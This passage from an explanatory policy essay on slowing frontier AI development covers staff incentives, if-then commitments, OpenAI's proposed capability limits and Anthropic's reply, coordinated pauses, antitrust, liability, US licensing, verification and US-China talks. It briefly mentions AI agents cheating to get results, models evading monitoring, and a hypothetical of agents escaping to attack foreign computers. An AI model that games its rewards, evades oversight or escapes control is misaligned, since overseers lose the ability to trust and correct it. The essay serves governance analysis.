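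### Making it safe for staff to stop

If the danger comes from subordinates who guess what their leaders want, the leaders should say clearly what they don't want. A chief executive who only demands more speed leaves engineers to decide which precautions to drop. Uber could have required written approval from a named person before anyone switched off an emergency brake. An AI company could require the same approval before anyone turns off monitoring of its agents or tests a dangerous model with internet access.

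Rules like these fail when staff believe the leader wants something else. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to the team that Sutskever and Leike led. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke this promise. It disbanded the team in 2024. Employees who saw that would reasonably have judged their leaders' priorities by how much computing power the team got instead of how much it was promised.

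Companies can also reward people for stopping work. Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord to halt the production line when they see a fault. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty, so the authorities hear about mistakes that pilots would otherwise hide. An AI company could promote people whose tests led it to cancel a launch.

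Employees' pay may discourage them from raising concerns. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of the company's shares, and a successful launch would raise their value by 2%, or $100,000. A small bonus for raising concerns would hardly offset that. The company could instead delay part of everyone's shares for several years and cancel some of the delayed shares after a serious safety failure.

Protected whistleblowing is useful when managers ignore a warning. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an ordinary engineer who finds a problem may be less protected. Whistleblowing also depends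 on someone outside the company with the expertise and authority to investigate.

### Fixing limits before a rival moves

If rivals push one another further, the remedy is to set limits before anyone is under pressure. In an "if-then commitment", a company promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will not proceed without particular safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree to such a promise, because it does not restrict the company until the danger is close.

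A company should not loosen the limit because a rival is careless, though the clauses that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted can allow this. It could instead promise to report the rival to the government and keep its own safeguards. But it might then lose customers, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause because it did not want to stop alone. A rule without exceptions is therefore likely to last only if someone other than the company enforces it.

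The limits also have to be measurable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If tests can't show whether a model has exceeded a limit, a company in a hurry can conclude that it hasn't.

Rivals also need a forum to settle such disputes, which Nazi agencies lacked once Hitler stopped calling his cabinet together. Six important companies back the Frontier Model Forum, but Ferguson points out that it is not a regulator. He mentions a stronger example, an institute that every American nuclear utility joined after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and that inspects its members' plants. One company's accident could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care how carefully the others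 worked.

Ferguson also quotes Andy Hall's four ingredients of effective regulation in America: independent experts, consequences for staying out, broad participation, and regulators, insurers or courts to back up the experts' judgments. AI companies have begun to let experts in, but those that refuse don't yet face serious consequences.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits for all frontier companies. On the 22nd Pachocki published the measure he wanted to use, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower loss means better predictions.

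OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that the models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Altman and Brockman set out the policy on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under the proposal:

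1. Companies agree on a limit to how capable their models may become.
2. Nobody crosses it until people's ability to monitor the models has reached an agreed milestone.
3. The companies then move to a higher limit, which has its own conditions.

The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

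The proposal is based on the view that competition is a large part of the problem. OpenAI argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". California had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier, so it also had a reason to look responsible. Whatever OpenAI's motives, a shared limit would restrain it too, but only if someone enforced the limit.

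Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit because it covers only the first stage of training. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can make it far more capable without changing the loss.

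The Japanese news site oaoage lists several of his examples, with scores from Anthropic's own index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model on this index.

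Kaplan raised two other problems. A company could change its loss by adjusting its training or the format of the test, and a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Models trained to get good results can learn to get them by cheating, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves.

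He proposed combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research, and having outside evaluators help check them. This combination would be harder to cheat, although his capability index is one company's internal measure. The two companies disagree mainly about how to measure progress, not about whether to have limits. Three days after Kaplan's reply, *MIT Technology Review* published an interview in which Pachocki said, "We must establish a stopping point."

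### Pledges that bind only when others join

Some leaders who blame competition have asked for help restraining everyone at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down.

A company can also make a conditional pledge, promising to hold back once named rivals have promised the same, so that it never has to hold back alone. Unlike an escape clause about rivals, such a pledge does not let one careless company lower the others' standards, because those standards stay the same if a company refuses to join. But everyone may wait for everyone else. A pledge that depends on China joining might never take effect, so smaller steps that need fewer partners would help.

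*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of such a scheme:

- Companies pause voluntarily when a model shows dangerous capabilities, under public pressure.
- They agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests all their models, and they all pause if any model fails.
- The law requires them to run tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

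The common auditor would remove much of the temptation to hide a failure, because the company that failed would not fall behind the others. But careful companies would have to stop because of a careless one, which might discourage them from joining.

### Antitrust law

American courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors to supply less. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court replied that people who think competition is harmful must take that argument to Congress. Courts could give the same answer to AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety.

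*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may discourage cooperation even when it would clearly do good. It lists joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources as possible forms of cooperation. These are probably easier to defend than a joint pause, because they need not deprive customers of anything. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that the law might prevent it.

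Antitrust law exists for good reasons. In 1969 the American government accused the country's main carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and the companies settled the case without admitting to a conspiracy. AI companies could similarly misuse a general exemption by agreeing to keep safety standards low or to shut out new competitors.

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private safety agreement between companies. Congress could allow specific agreements under public supervision, or companies could ask the Justice Department for its view in advance. The government could also set the limit itself, which would make an agreement unnecessary. Antitrust law does not stop a company from pausing alone, and it generally lets rivals lobby together for a law that binds them all, so it is a poor excuse for opposing regulation.

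### Liability

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even if its customers don't notice. Its competitors are liable too, so liability does not put one company at a disadvantage for being careful.

Liability works less well for the largest disasters, and if one killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It would not spend $20 billion to remove the risk, although society would gain far more.

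Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would want to inspect an AI company before anything went wrong. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices. Liability also has little influence on a leader who cares more about winning than about money, or on a government that runs its own AI programme.

### American control over releases

The American government recently showed how quickly it can stop a release. President Trump was due to sign an order on AI oversight on 21 May 2026 but postponed it because he worried it would hinder America's lead over China. Ferguson says the version Trump signed on 2 June was weaker. It asks some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before releasing them.

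On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order says it does not require licences.

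A licensing system could take a lot of pressure off companies if they all had to meet the same standard, because none could get ahead by skipping a test. It is not clear that this system held them all to the same standard. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models while its rivals kept selling theirs. In early November the government was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information. Officials may have good reasons to keep some security tests secret, but a company cannot plan its safeguards around rules it has not seen, and secrecy makes it easier to favour one company over another.

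A published law could still fail because the regulator has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require the federal testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it had too few staff to meet its deadline, developers could release their models before the evaluation was finished.

In September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

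In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls were not enough. By November he wanted a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and external evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and control the overall pace of development. He also wanted states to be free to go further in most areas.

### How verification builds confidence

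In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to race, each needed to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would hold back. Suppose one of them is only 50% sure. Inspectors visiting its rival would catch a secret programme 80% of the time and wrongly report one 10% of the time when there is none. If they find nothing, the state can raise its confidence to about 82%, which is enough.

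In this example, inspectors who caught 56% of secret programmes would be good enough. But a very suspicious state, one that began only 20% sure, would need inspectors who caught about 89% of them.

Early warning also makes trust less risky. In the same example, a state that held back while its rival raced got 0. If inspectors gave it time to respond, that outcome might be worth 1, and the state would need only 50% confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. Verification helps less with a state that would rather race alone than share restraint, because such a state must also expect a penalty for racing.

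Outsiders can already test any model that a company sells and use satellites to spot large data centres, though satellites cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee their AI agents. According to the paper, independent evaluators will monitor such figures at Anthropic.

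Amodei calls these embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company would find it hard to hide a large training run from people with the same access as its employees. But Anthropic volunteered for this arrangement, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

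METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what such access can achieve. METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster, but let METR say that it had done so. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not give clear answers.

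Competition therefore makes verification harder, because the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up. A trusted evaluator can partly solve this by examining that evidence in private and reporting only whether the company kept its promise. OpenAI's September pause would be more convincing to its rivals if such an evaluator had confirmed it.

### The state of talks between the United States and China

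The two governments have agreed to talk about AI safety but have not announced any limit on how capable AI may become. Trump and Xi agreed on a safety channel in September, and Amodei also mentions steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use the hotline to quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can stop an accident from becoming a war, but it doesn't slow AI development.

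After the November summit, Bessent said the leaders wanted to keep humans involved in military decisions. This builds on an understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Such promises are very hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

Limits on training would be easier to check, since the largest models need huge numbers of advanced chips in data centers that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, or the chips could automatically transmit records of their use. But inspectors would see commercial and military secrets, and better training methods could let a country make more progress with fewer chips.

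Export controls complicate the talks. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping advanced chips from it. The controls may preserve an American lead, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that Washington wants an advantage more than restraint. As a compromise, the United States could sell China some chips that inspectors can monitor, but that would be risky until the monitoring was known to work.

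The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Such a body would need China's participation to do much good, and the current talks are far from that.

### Which measures work under more than one explanation

| Measure | Cause it mainly addresses | How it could fail | Value if another cause matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
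| Persuading or replacing leaders | Leaders' aims | Staff and investors resist, or rivals carry on | Low |
| A committee that can stop releases | Leaders' aims | Members defer to the chief executive | Moderate |
| Clear prohibitions and rewards for stopping | Staff guessing what leaders want | Shares and promotions still reward speed | Moderate |
| Protected whistleblowing | Staff guessing what leaders want | Nobody can act on the report | High |
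| Fixed limits without exceptions for rivals | Escalation between rivals | The company drops them under pressure | Moderate |
| Conditional pledges | Competition | One refusal blocks the deal | Low if leaders want to race anyway |
| Licences for every frontier company | Competition | The regulator is weak, secretive or biased | High |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Competition | The worst damage exceeds what anyone can pay | Moderate |
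| A treaty with verification | Competition between states | A country hides a programme | Moderate |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Several | The company controls access and publication | High |

Embedded evaluators, protected whistleblowing and a fair licensing system look useful whichever explanation is right. An evaluator can expose a reckless chief executive, notice that staff have quietly dropped a precaution, or reassure a rival that a company is keeping its word. A whistleblower can reveal these facts if the evaluator misses them. Neither can stop a release, so someone else needs the power to act on what they find.

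A licensing authority would have that power over both a leader who wants to race and one who feels forced to. It would need published standards, enough staff to meet its deadlines and a right of appeal to the courts. Even then, it would not restrain a government that itself wanted to win the race, and a president who saw AI mainly as a contest with China could tell the authority to approve everything.

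Evaluators and whistleblower protection are also the easiest of these measures to start with. They don't require a treaty with China or an antitrust exemption, and they would still be useful if the race proved less dangerous than people fear. Congress could require both at every American frontier company and prevent the companies from deciding alone what the evaluators may publish.
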